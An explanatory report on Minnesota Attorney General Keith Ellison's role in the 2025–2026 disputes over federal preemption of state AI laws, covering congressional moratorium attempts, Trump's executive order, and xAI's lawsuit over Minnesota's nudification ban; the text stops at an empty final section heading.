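# Keith Ellison and the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws, late 2025

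## What was the dispute over state AI laws, and where did Ellison stand before late 2025?

Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison was one of several dozen state attorneys general, Republicans and Democrats, who opposed federal attempts in 2025 to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. Republicans in Congress tried first in that summer's budget bill and again in the autumn, in the annual defense bill. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Supporters wanted to spare AI companies from different rules in fifty states, which they called a "patchwork". Opponents replied that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state laws.

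A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. Ellison belongs to the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, Minnesota's Democratic party. He served in the Minnesota House and then in Congress before first winning election as attorney general in 2018 (MPR News, *Keith Ellison wins Democratic nomination in Minnesota attorney general race*, 2026). He still holds the office and won re-election on November 3, 2026, defeating the Republican Ron Schutz (Wermus, *Minnesota elections*, 2026).

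Minnesota law requires the attorney general to investigate "unfair, discriminatory, and other unlawful practices in business", according to the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Additional Duties of Attorney General* (2025). The attorney general must also enforce the consumer fraud statutes and advise the governor and legislature on what further consumer laws the state needs. These duties don't depend on a statute about AI. When Ellison sued TikTok in August 2025, he relied on Minnesota's general law against deceptive trade practices and consumer fraud, according to the Washington Examiner's *Minnesota AG sues TikTok, alleging app preys on young people* (2025).

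His office also defends state statutes in court. In August 2026, for example, it opposed a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block a new Minnesota law against nudification, the use of AI to make fake nude or sexual images from pictures of real people. A federal bar on state AI laws would take away laws that Ellison enforces and give companies a new argument against laws that he defends.

### Federal preemption

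Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find preemption without such a statement, for instance when a company could not obey both the state and the federal rule. Congress decides how far preemption goes. It can set a minimum standard that states may exceed (a federal floor) or forbid states to go beyond the federal standard (a federal ceiling).

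A federal agency can preempt state law too, but only within the power Congress gave it. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, because such an order directs only the executive branch. It can direct Justice Department lawyers to argue in court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but a judge decides whether it does.

In 2002, for example, Minnesota's legislature restricted what internet service providers may do with their customers' personal information. A section of that law expires when federal legislation preempting such state rules takes effect, according to a note published by the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, would need authority from a statute to preempt the Minnesota rule. A presidential order calling the rule a burden on business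 would leave it in force.

### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its portion of the budget bill on May 11, 2025, and approved it three days later. The text included a ten-year moratorium, which would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted in Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). States could still have passed such laws, but opponents pointed out that they would have had little reason to if nobody could enforce them.

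Within the week, forty attorneys general wrote to Congress through the nonpartisan National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The attorneys general of Colorado, Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont organized the letter, and 36 others joined them, according to *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2025). Minnesota was among the 36.

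Their main objection was that the bill replaced state law with nothing. Preemption usually comes with a federal rule, so that a consumer who loses the state's protection gains some other one, perhaps weaker. Here Congress would have cleared the field and left it empty for a decade. The signers warned of harm to hundreds of existing and pending laws, from legislatures under both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, a release promoting the opponents' case, lists the kinds of law they had in mind:

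- bans on AI-generated explicit material and on deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio of real people;
- protections for renters where landlords use algorithms to set rents;
- limits on spam calls and texts;
- duties to tell consumers when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI.

The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. By then its drafters had changed the moratorium in ways that mattered for Minnesota. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the revised text covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had entered interstate commerce, and exempted those imposing criminal penalties. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, wrote afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

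In the Senate, the moratorium first faced a procedural obstacle. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but the Byrd Rule excludes provisions from such bills if they are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore revised the moratorium so that states would have to observe a "temporary pause" on AI enforcement to remain eligible for additional funds from a federal broadband program. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, accepted that version, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy.

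The amount of money a state could lose was disputed. The original Senate text concerned $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that even the revised language put the broadband program's entire $42 billion at risk.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block state laws on child safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened it from ten years to five and exempted some state laws. She then abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium on July 4.

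Preemption had more support than the vote margin suggested. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, as MeriTalk reported, so the 99 votes included people who still wanted preemption. Some Republican objections were also specific to this provision. Axios (2025) reported that senators disliked its threat to popular internet grants as well as to their own states' AI laws. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption. By November the attorneys general were writing to Congress again, this time about the defense bill.

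### Opposition in Minnesota

Minnesota legislators from both parties criticized the moratorium, though one saw some merit in it. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Federal proposal to bar state AI regulations hits bipartisan resistance in Minnesota* (2025) quoted two state senators with records on technology. Erin Maye Quade, a Democrat who had brought bills against deepfake sexual imagery and dynamic pricing by AI, called AI "one of a few nonpartisan issues that still exists". She thought that in a perfect world the federal government would take the lead, but she objected that the budget bill contained no safeguards, as did the attorneys general.

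Eric Lucero, a Republican, defended states as laboratories of democracy, but he sympathized with the idea of a federal moratorium and did not know how he would vote on it in Congress. He compared AI to the interstate highways, which have one set of standards across state lines, but said that drivers who dislike those standards can take back roads, while people have no such choice with AI. His doubts show that the state was not united against preemption, and that a legislator could want national rules but still hesitate to support a bill that didn't provide any.

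### Minnesota's AI laws by autumn 2025

Minnesota had several narrow AI laws, most of them recent, rather than a single AI statute. The law firm Orrick's tracker and MultiState's *Minnesota AI Policy Overview* list them. The oldest, from 2020, requires police to get a warrant before using a drone with facial recognition. The others apply to companies, campaigns and private individuals.

| Law | In force | What it does | Penalties |
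|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 2023 | Forbids sharing realistic fake intimate or sexual images of a person without consent | Criminal; also civil suits, with civil penalties of up to $100,000 |
| Election deepfakes | 2023, amended 2024 | Forbids sharing deepfakes near an election, without the depicted person's consent, to injure a candidate or influence the result | Criminal; a convicted candidate forfeits the nomination or office |
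| Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act | July 1, 2025 | Makes certain social media companies publish how their algorithms rank content | None specified in Orrick's tracker |
| Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act | July 31, 2025 | Lets people opt out of profiling behind important automated decisions and question the results | Civil, up to $7,500 per violation |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse images | August 1, 2025 | Extends the existing ban to obscene generated images indistinguishable from an actual minor | Criminal |

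The House's moratorium exempted criminal penalties, so prosecutors could probably have kept charging people under the deepfake and child abuse laws. The exemption would not have covered the social media act, the privacy act's rules on automated decisions, or victims' civil suits over sexual deepfakes. Cantwell's committee staff read the moratorium similarly, listing civil remedies for sexual images and the automated-decision provisions of privacy laws among the rules at risk.

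The privacy act mattered most for Ellison because only he can enforce it, and individuals cannot sue under it. The act covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, when a business uses the result to decide matters such as housing, insurance, a job or a loan. A person who is turned down can ask for the reason and, where feasible, what would have changed the outcome. If the data were wrong, the person can have them corrected and the decision made again.

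The legislature funded four more attorneys and an investigator for Ellison's office, mainly for this work. Until January 31, 2026, the office had to warn a business and give it 30 days to correct a violation before taking action. If the House version of the moratorium had become law with the rest of the budget bill on July 4, Ellison would already have been barred from enforcing the profiling rules when they took effect four weeks later.

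### What Ellison himself said

There is no known statement by Ellison himself on the moratorium from these months. The press-release index in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Communications from the Attorney General's Office* has nothing on the May letter, the moratorium or the Senate vote through mid-August 2025. Its one entry for July 1, the day of the vote, is about the office's ranking among Minnesota's top workplaces. The index doesn't cover interviews or social media posts, so he may have spoken about the moratorium elsewhere. It does have many entries on his lawsuits against the Trump administration over health funding, schools and disaster aid, so he was publicizing other disputes with Washington.

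Other signers spoke publicly about the moratorium. Tim Griffin, the Republican attorney general of Arkansas, applauded the Senate's vote the same day and noted that he had signed the letter (Arkansas Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Griffin Applauds Removal of AI Regulatory Moratorium*, 2025). Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, also a Republican, had appeared with Cantwell and Blackburn in June to warn that the moratorium would leave consumers at the mercy of big technology companies. Six Democratic attorneys general sent the Senate a further letter on June 23, arguing that fears of a patchwork of state laws were overstated, but Ellison was not among them (Fox Rothschild, 2025). His only documented part in the summer's fight was signing the earlier letter, which others had organized.

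Ellison's own remarks that come closest to the dispute are about the privacy act. In a July 28 release from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *New Minnesota law creates stronger privacy protections for residents* (2025), he said, "I look forward to this law taking effect and to enforcing it." He discussed location tracking, the sale of personal data and disinformation built from social media profiles, while the law's lead author, Representative Steve Elkins, raised AI and automated decisions. Neither man mentioned preemption.

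Ellison was already treating AI as a consumer protection matter by then. In February his office published a report on the effects of AI and social media on young people, with recommendations for the state legislature. In August he joined 43 other attorneys general in a letter to AI companies about chatbots that flirt and role-play romance with children, as the radio station KOOL 98 reported.

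## What did Ellison and his fellow attorneys general tell Congress about the defense bill?

On November 25, 2025, Ellison and 35 other attorneys general signed a letter asking congressional leaders to keep a moratorium on state AI laws out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defense policy bill. Congress almost always passes the NDAA, so members often try to attach unrelated provisions to it. Eight days before the letter, House Republican leaders had disclosed that they were considering adding AI preemption to the bill. They dropped the idea a week after the letter.

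### The plan to use the defense bill

The plan to put preemption in the NDAA became public on November 17, when House majority leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News, "We're still looking at trying to do that." Republican leaders were searching for another bill to use after the budget bill. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group that opposed the plan, reproduced the report.

President Trump endorsed it the next day. On Truth Social, he called for "one Federal Standard" and warned that China would otherwise catch up in AI. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he wrote, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also called for national standards, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI*.

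The Senate was the main obstacle. In the summer, Republicans had used a procedure that requires only a simple majority. The NDAA needed 60 votes, and they held 53 seats. Lima-Strong (2025), in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*, expected supporters to need a narrower version than the summer's. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already called the provision "a poison pill" and promised to block it.

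Nobody had published the text of a preemption provision when the attorneys general wrote. *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2025), from one of the letter's organizers, cited only "public reporting" that lawmakers might try to insert a ban. A week later, *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reported that the exact wording was still unknown. The signers therefore had to guess, and they argued against a broad ban like the one the Senate had rejected 99 to 1 in July. A narrower provision might have met some of their objections, for instance by exempting child safety laws.

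On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption (Bloomberg Law, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Congressional leaders released the negotiated bill without preemption late on December 7 (the blog Spiegelstuff, 2025). The Senate approved the bill on December 17 (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025), and it became law that month. The act still included a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies, and many more AI provisions elsewhere (Kraus, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, 2026).

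### What the attorneys general argued

The letter was a short follow-up to one that forty attorneys general had sent in May, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. The attorneys general warned of AI-enabled "scams", "delusional generative AI outputs" that endanger mental health, and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways", as quoted in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*.

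The North Carolina Department of Justice gave more detail, which it attributed to recent reporting. It mentioned grandparent scams, in which a caller typically pretends to be a grandchild who urgently needs money. It also mentioned AI that had reinforced users' delusions or encouraged self-harm and suicidal thoughts in both adults and children. It gave no figures on how common such cases are. Kelley Drye noted that chatbots' conversations with children were one of the attorneys general's newer concerns. Ellison had signed a letter to AI companies on that subject in August.

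To argue that the states in particular should regulate AI, the attorneys general pointed to what state legislatures had already done. NAAG, the association that sent both letters, listed the kinds of law that opponents had cited in May, such as bans on explicit deepfakes, along with laws against deceiving voters and consumers and laws protecting people's identities in endorsements and AI-generated content. Twenty states also had comprehensive privacy laws, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions.

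Minnesota had several of these kinds of laws, including its two deepfake laws and the privacy act that only Ellison can enforce, so he had a direct interest in keeping them.

Kelley Drye quoted the attorneys general as wanting "narrowly tailored" AI laws to "complement longstanding" laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Those older laws already apply to AI tools, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025). But consumer law is a poor fit for some of the harms on the list. A student who shares a fake nude image of a classmate isn't selling anything or deceiving a customer. This weakens the argument, which a supporter of a moratorium could make, that the older laws leave states with little need for AI statutes. Without a text, the attorneys general also couldn't know whether a moratorium would leave the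 older laws alone.

They also argued that states could respond faster than Congress, which had set no national standards. MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025) quotes them as writing that a moratorium "would put us behind by tying states' hands". Reuters quoted their warning that rushing to block state laws in these circumstances "risks disastrous consequences for our communities". This repeated the main objection from May, that Congress would remove state protections and put nothing in their place. The objection is strong against a moratorium alone but much weaker against preemption that comes with serious federal rules.

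The letter closed by offering to help write such rules. If Congress was serious about AI, the attorneys general wrote, "the states look forward to working with you on a substantive effort". NAAG's summary mentions "thoughtful federal regulation" but does not specify whether states should be able to set stricter rules. Two Democratic attorneys general who wrote to Congress separately gave different answers to that question.

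California Attorney General Rob Bonta (2025) signed the joint letter and had also sent his own on November 21. He wrote that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". He argued that regulation and innovation can coexist, since California had a pioneering privacy law and was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. The state's main rules for advanced AI models are weaker evidence for this because they had only just passed. Bonta also asked Congress to keep the defense bill focused on national defense and service members and their families.

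Phil Weiser of Colorado had helped organize the May letter but did not sign the November one. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he endorsed his colleagues' offer and opposed a broad moratorium. However, he thought the best federal framework would preempt state law in most areas and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. He also criticized his own state's law against AI discrimination, which he had asked the legislature to revise. Ellison could have signed the joint letter while holding either man's view.

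### Who signed

Letitia James of New York and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, both Democrats, organized the letter with two Republicans, Derek Brown of Utah and John Formella of New Hampshire. NAAG lists 36 signing jurisdictions: 32 states (including Minnesota), the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands.

Other counts differ. Reuters reported 35 states and the District of Columbia, apparently counting the three territories as states. Connecticut's attorney general announced a coalition of 37, according to MLex. Riley (2025), in *AGs Urge Congress To Reject Trump's Ban On State AI Laws*, gave 32 states, which matches NAAG's list without the District of Columbia and the territories. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) page for the letter lists "NE", the abbreviation for Nebraska, where NAAG's press release lists Nevada.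 The North Carolina and Illinois announcements also name Nevada, so "NE" is probably an error.

Most of the signers were Democrats, but Republicans signed too, including the attorneys general of Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Ohio, South Carolina and Tennessee. The Republicans signed a week after President Trump, a fellow Republican, had publicly asked for the provision.

Some Republican states also had AI laws to protect. House Democrats pointed out in a letter that Utah required certain businesses to disclose their use of generative AI and had added rules on mental health chatbots that year (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

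The signers agreed that Congress should not impose a blanket ban, but not necessarily on how to regulate AI. Eighteen states did not sign, including Arkansas, whose Republican attorney general, Tim Griffin, had signed in May. Colorado was also among the eighteen, but Weiser opposed the moratorium in his own letter, so not signing did not necessarily mean supporting it.

### Ellison's part

Ellison is not known to have discussed the November letter in any press release, post or interview. On the day it went out, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit by Ellison and 20 other plaintiffs over federal cuts to long-term housing for homeless people (*Attorney General Ellison sues over HUD policy*, 2025).

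Some attorneys general who had only joined the letter commented on it. Kwame Raoul of Illinois said Congress was trying to limit the states instead of creating its own regulatory framework. In the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul Pushes Back on Potential State AI Law Ban* (2025), Josh Kaul of Wisconsin warned that a ban would be a major mistake.

Ellison's office does publicize letters that others organize. In 2026 it announced that he had joined one against a federal bill (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison and bipartisan coalition oppose KIDS Act*, 2026) and another asking Congress for a comprehensive AI framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Still, the lack of a known statement in November 2025 is weak evidence about his priorities, because the office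 may have been busy with the housing case.

For the second time that year, Ellison put his office behind a request to reject a moratorium by signing the letter. His signature doesn't show whether he helped write it or which of its arguments mattered most to him. He also may not share the views the organizers expressed in their own names. James, for example, told reporters that every state should be able to "enact and enforce its own AI regulations", which sounds less open to federal preemption than the joint letter's closing offer.

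### Why the provision failed

Much of the opposition was public before the attorneys general wrote. On November 19, civil rights and consumer organizations sent congressional leaders a letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). State legislators followed on November 24. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counted more than 290 of them from 43 states. The group's breakdown by party, 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, adds up to only 280, but the Republican share was still large.

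The day after the attorneys general's letter, 81 House Democrats sent their own, which Rep. Matsui's office published. Betty McCollum, Angie Craig and Kelly Morrison of Minnesota were among them. The Democrats made many of the same arguments as the attorneys general and also objected that Republican leaders were using a must-pass bill to avoid public debate and the regular committee process.

Senators had more direct power over the outcome, because Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass the defense bill. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said states had to be allowed to take the lead, as quoted in IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. In a letter from the Office of Sen. Markey, senators urged their fellow Democrats to vote against the entire defense bill if it contained the moratorium. Some Republicans also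 opposed the moratorium, including several governors and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who called it "a terrible provision".

Leaders needed votes from both parties for the defense budget, so they had good reason to leave out a provision that could lose them some of those votes. Scalise's own explanation is consistent with this. He called the preemption measure important but said that "you have to build a separate coalition" for it, according to PYMNTS.

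The attorneys general may have helped make the provision politically difficult, but there is little direct evidence of this. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credited state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, and did not mention attorneys general. That account comes from a group that had campaigned against the provision, so it is not a neutral judgment of who mattered. The House Democrats cited attorneys general as evidence of bipartisan opposition, but they meant the forty who had written in May.

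Congress never voted on the provision, so there is no roll call from which to judge whether the November letter changed anyone's mind. Its most likely contribution was to confirm that Republican law enforcement officials still opposed a moratorium after Trump had endorsed one. The Democratic votes that leaders needed in the Senate were in doubt before the attorneys general wrote.

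## How did Ellison respond to Trump's executive order, and what did the order lead to in Minnesota?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, four days after congressional leaders released a defense bill without AI preemption. A week later, Ellison and 22 other attorneys general told the FCC that it had no authority to override state AI laws, but they were answering a question the FCC had asked in September, before Trump signed the order.

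Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026), Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) and a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) are accounts of the order's first six months. None of them gives Ellison's view of the order or mentions a lawsuit by him against it, though he may have spoken about it elsewhere. Phil Weiser of Colorado threatened to sue, but Broadband Breakfast attributed that threat to Weiser alone.

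### What the order told federal agencies to do

In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained that state AI laws created a patchwork that was hard on start-ups, that they pushed companies to build "ideological bias" into AI models, and that some regulated beyond the state's borders. He singled out only Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. He wanted his administration to act against the most onerous state laws until Congress passed a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

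Bullock (2025) wrote in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Minnesota could enforce its AI laws on December 12 as it had the day before.

Trump's order first gave the US attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order suggested arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but it allowed other grounds too. Bullock, who works for the legal research group LawAI, doubted that either argument would succeed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that state laws generally don't violate the commerce clause unless they deliberately favor in-state businesses, so a law that treats Minnesota and California companies alike is hard to challenge on that ground. The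 preemption argument was difficult because there were few federal regulations on AI for a state law to conflict with.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order didn't mention any Minnesota law. The second category, read broadly, might have covered the state's requirement that social media companies publish how their algorithms rank content. A listed law would have stayed in force, but the state could have faced a lawsuit and lost federal money.

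The money came mainly from a $42.45 billion broadband program, which Senator Cruz had also tried to use in the summer. States with listed laws would lose eligibility for "non-deployment" funds, money for purposes other than building networks. Bullock cited an estimate that these funds totaled more than $21 billion nationwide, and he thought the funding threat was the part of the order most likely to influence state legislators. By his account, Cruz's final version would have threatened only states that accepted new funding, while the order threatened any state with a listed law.

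It was uncertain whether the administration could lawfully withhold the money. Congress had set a formula for dividing it and not authorized the department to hold it back over unrelated policies. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island had ruled against a similar attempt to attach immigration conditions to transportation grants. But the broadband statute protects the department's decisions from most legal challenges unless they involve corruption, fraud or misconduct.

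Trump also told all agencies to consider putting conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting AI law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. For example, an agreement covering Minnesota's privacy act would have stopped Ellison, the only person who can enforce it, from doing so, though the act would have remained law.

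The order also told the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, to explain in a policy statement when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The theory is that a state that forces a company to make its model less accurate is forcing it to deceive customers. Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used that ban to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law, and noted that a policy statement generally can't preempt state law on its own.

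Finally, the order directed two White House advisers to propose a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflicted with the order's policy. They were not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI data centers and computing infrastructure, or state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposal, so the task force could still challenge a child safety law, and agencies could still withhold money from a state that had one.

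### How far the agencies got

The administration carried out only part of the order on time. Axios found three overdue items in April 2026, and all three were still missing when WLF published its commentary on June 22.

| Instruction | Due | Position on June 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | January 10 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department's list of onerous laws | March 11 | Not published |
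| Conditions on broadband funds | March 11 | Not issued |
| FTC policy statement | March 11 | Not issued |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
| Proposal for a federal law | No deadline | Published in March |

The Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created the task force and put the US attorney general or a designee in charge. WLF credited the task force with its first win in April, in Colorado. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued to block the state's algorithmic discrimination law. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Weiser agreed the same day to pause enforcement. xAI sued Minnesota in July, but the Justice Department played a smaller part in that case.

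### The letter to the FCC

The attorneys general sent their letter to the FCC on December 18, 2025, the date given in Broadband Breakfast and on the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Weiser led the group of 21 Democrats and the Republican attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah. Ellison signed for Minnesota, but neither source quotes him separately.

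The FCC's inquiry was mainly about state and local rules that slow the construction of wired networks, such as permit procedures and fees. It also asked whether state laws limiting the use of AI might be "effectively prohibiting the provision of wireline telecommunications services". That wording comes from Section 253 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which bars states from prohibiting anyone, outright or in effect, from offering telecommunications services.

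The attorneys general first objected that the question was too vague to support any action under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules. Their main argument was that the FCC cannot preempt state AI laws because AI is an information service, which the FCC has no authority to regulate. Federal law distinguishes information services, which create or process information, from telecommunications services, which carry customers' messages. A company that offers a chatbot does not provide a telecommunications service just because its customers reach it over a phone line.

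They added that the FCC had never read Section 253 as covering state oversight of "decisions made by software". They argued that this reading would commit the FCC to overseeing almost every industry, including autonomous vehicles and legal services. They also warned that preemption would harm states' interest in protecting their residents. States are often the first to receive consumers' complaints, which California's announcement gave as a reason to leave the job to them.

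The jurisdictional argument is strong, and some supporters of preemption accept it. Bullock quoted one of them, Lawrence Spiwak, who thought the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed. Courts have also become less willing to let agencies claim new powers under old statutes.

INCOMPAS, a trade association that supported the inquiry, wanted the FCC to look at a narrower set of state laws, those that limit the use of AI in managing networks, preventing fraud or automating permits. The attorneys general's argument is weaker for these laws, since a state that stopped a carrier from using AI to run its network might hinder telecommunications. But Minnesota's AI laws are mostly about deepfakes, social media and consumer data, so this narrower preemption would probably not affect most of them.

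### Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's legislators passed another AI law in spring 2026 despite the order. House File 1606, which bans nudification tools, passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0. Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7, and it took effect on August 1.

Three women had testified for the bill in February. A man they had all known and trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Ellison's main court brief defending the law. One of the women said he had done the same to more than 80 other women.

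Minnesota already had a law against sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. The new law applies earlier, when someone makes the image, and it penalizes the company that provides the tool instead of the user. Companies must not let users generate an image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part not visible in the original image. The ban covers images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the person shown. Intimate parts include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026).

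Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. The law exempts images that a person makes with substantial technical or artistic skill, for example in Photoshop.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Ellison in his official capacity on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The company makes Grok Imagine, which generates and edits images. According to one estimate submitted to Minnesota legislators, a newly launched image-editing tool on a major social media site produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Ellison's office has identified the tool as Grok.

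The lawsuit rests on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, lists no other legal theory. Preemption is a separate issue because it concerns whether the federal government or a state makes the rule, while the First Amendment limits both. If xAI wins, Minnesota could lose the law even if Congress never regulates AI, and Congress could not save it by allowing states to pass such laws. Congress could also preempt the ban even if the First Amendment allows it.

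xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images without consent. It argues that the ban goes much further. The law could cover a satirical picture of a shirtless politician or an image made with the subject's consent, and it has no exceptions for artistic, medical or journalistic work. xAI also objects that a company can be liable even if it forbids nudification and enforces its rules. It considers existing laws against sharing such images a less restrictive solution.

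### Ellison's defense

To get a preliminary injunction, a court order blocking the law while the case continues, xAI had to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. In a brief the court stamped on August 14, Ellison first argued that xAI had waited nearly three months after Walz signed the law. He also argued that its losses would be financial and that it could switch off the feature in question.

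The brief then disputes xAI's right to make a free speech claim. xAI's policies prohibit nudification, and it has sued users who got around them, so Ellison's lawyers argue that it can't represent the interests of users who want to make these images. They also argue that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because Grok Imagine is a tool and its users decide what to create.

The lawyers use the same distinction to argue for a more lenient test. A law that restricts speech because of its content survives only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A content-neutral law needs only to serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. According to the brief, Minnesota's law is neutral because it regulates what a tool can do. This is the most doubtful part of the defense, since one has to look at what an image shows to know whether the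 tool broke the law. Ellison's lawyers argue as a fallback that the ban would also pass the stricter test.

Their reply on existing laws is more convincing. Laws against sharing help only after someone has made the image, and according to testimony cited in the brief, more than half of victims don't know who did it. xAI reported that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Those figures suggest that xAI catches a lot of abuse, but also that existing laws have not prevented it.

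xAI also has a heavy burden because it wants the court to reject the law as a whole. It must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The First Amendment doesn't protect child sexual abuse images or obscenity, and the brief points out that xAI gave no figures on how many protected images the ban would affect.

These are his office's legal arguments, but Ellison's own public statements on the case were mostly about the victims. After the first ruling, he said in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) that he was "extremely proud to be defending this law". He did not mention preemption or the executive order in that statement or in his statements announcing the August brief and the September ruling.

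### The Justice Department's filing

On August 18, the day before the hearing on the injunction, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views without joining a case. The department did not take a side on the injunction, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, though several headlines described the filing as support for xAI. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. It also warned about a patchwork of state rules, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*.

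That warning repeated a central argument of the executive order, but it is unclear whether the AI Litigation Task Force prepared the filing. The department had gone further in Colorado, where it joined xAI's case, and it had sued Minnesota directly in 2026 over a ban on prediction markets. Still, the filing shows that the order's exception for child safety gave Minnesota limited protection, because the department criticized a law that Ellison was defending partly as a way to protect children.

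### The rulings and the appeal

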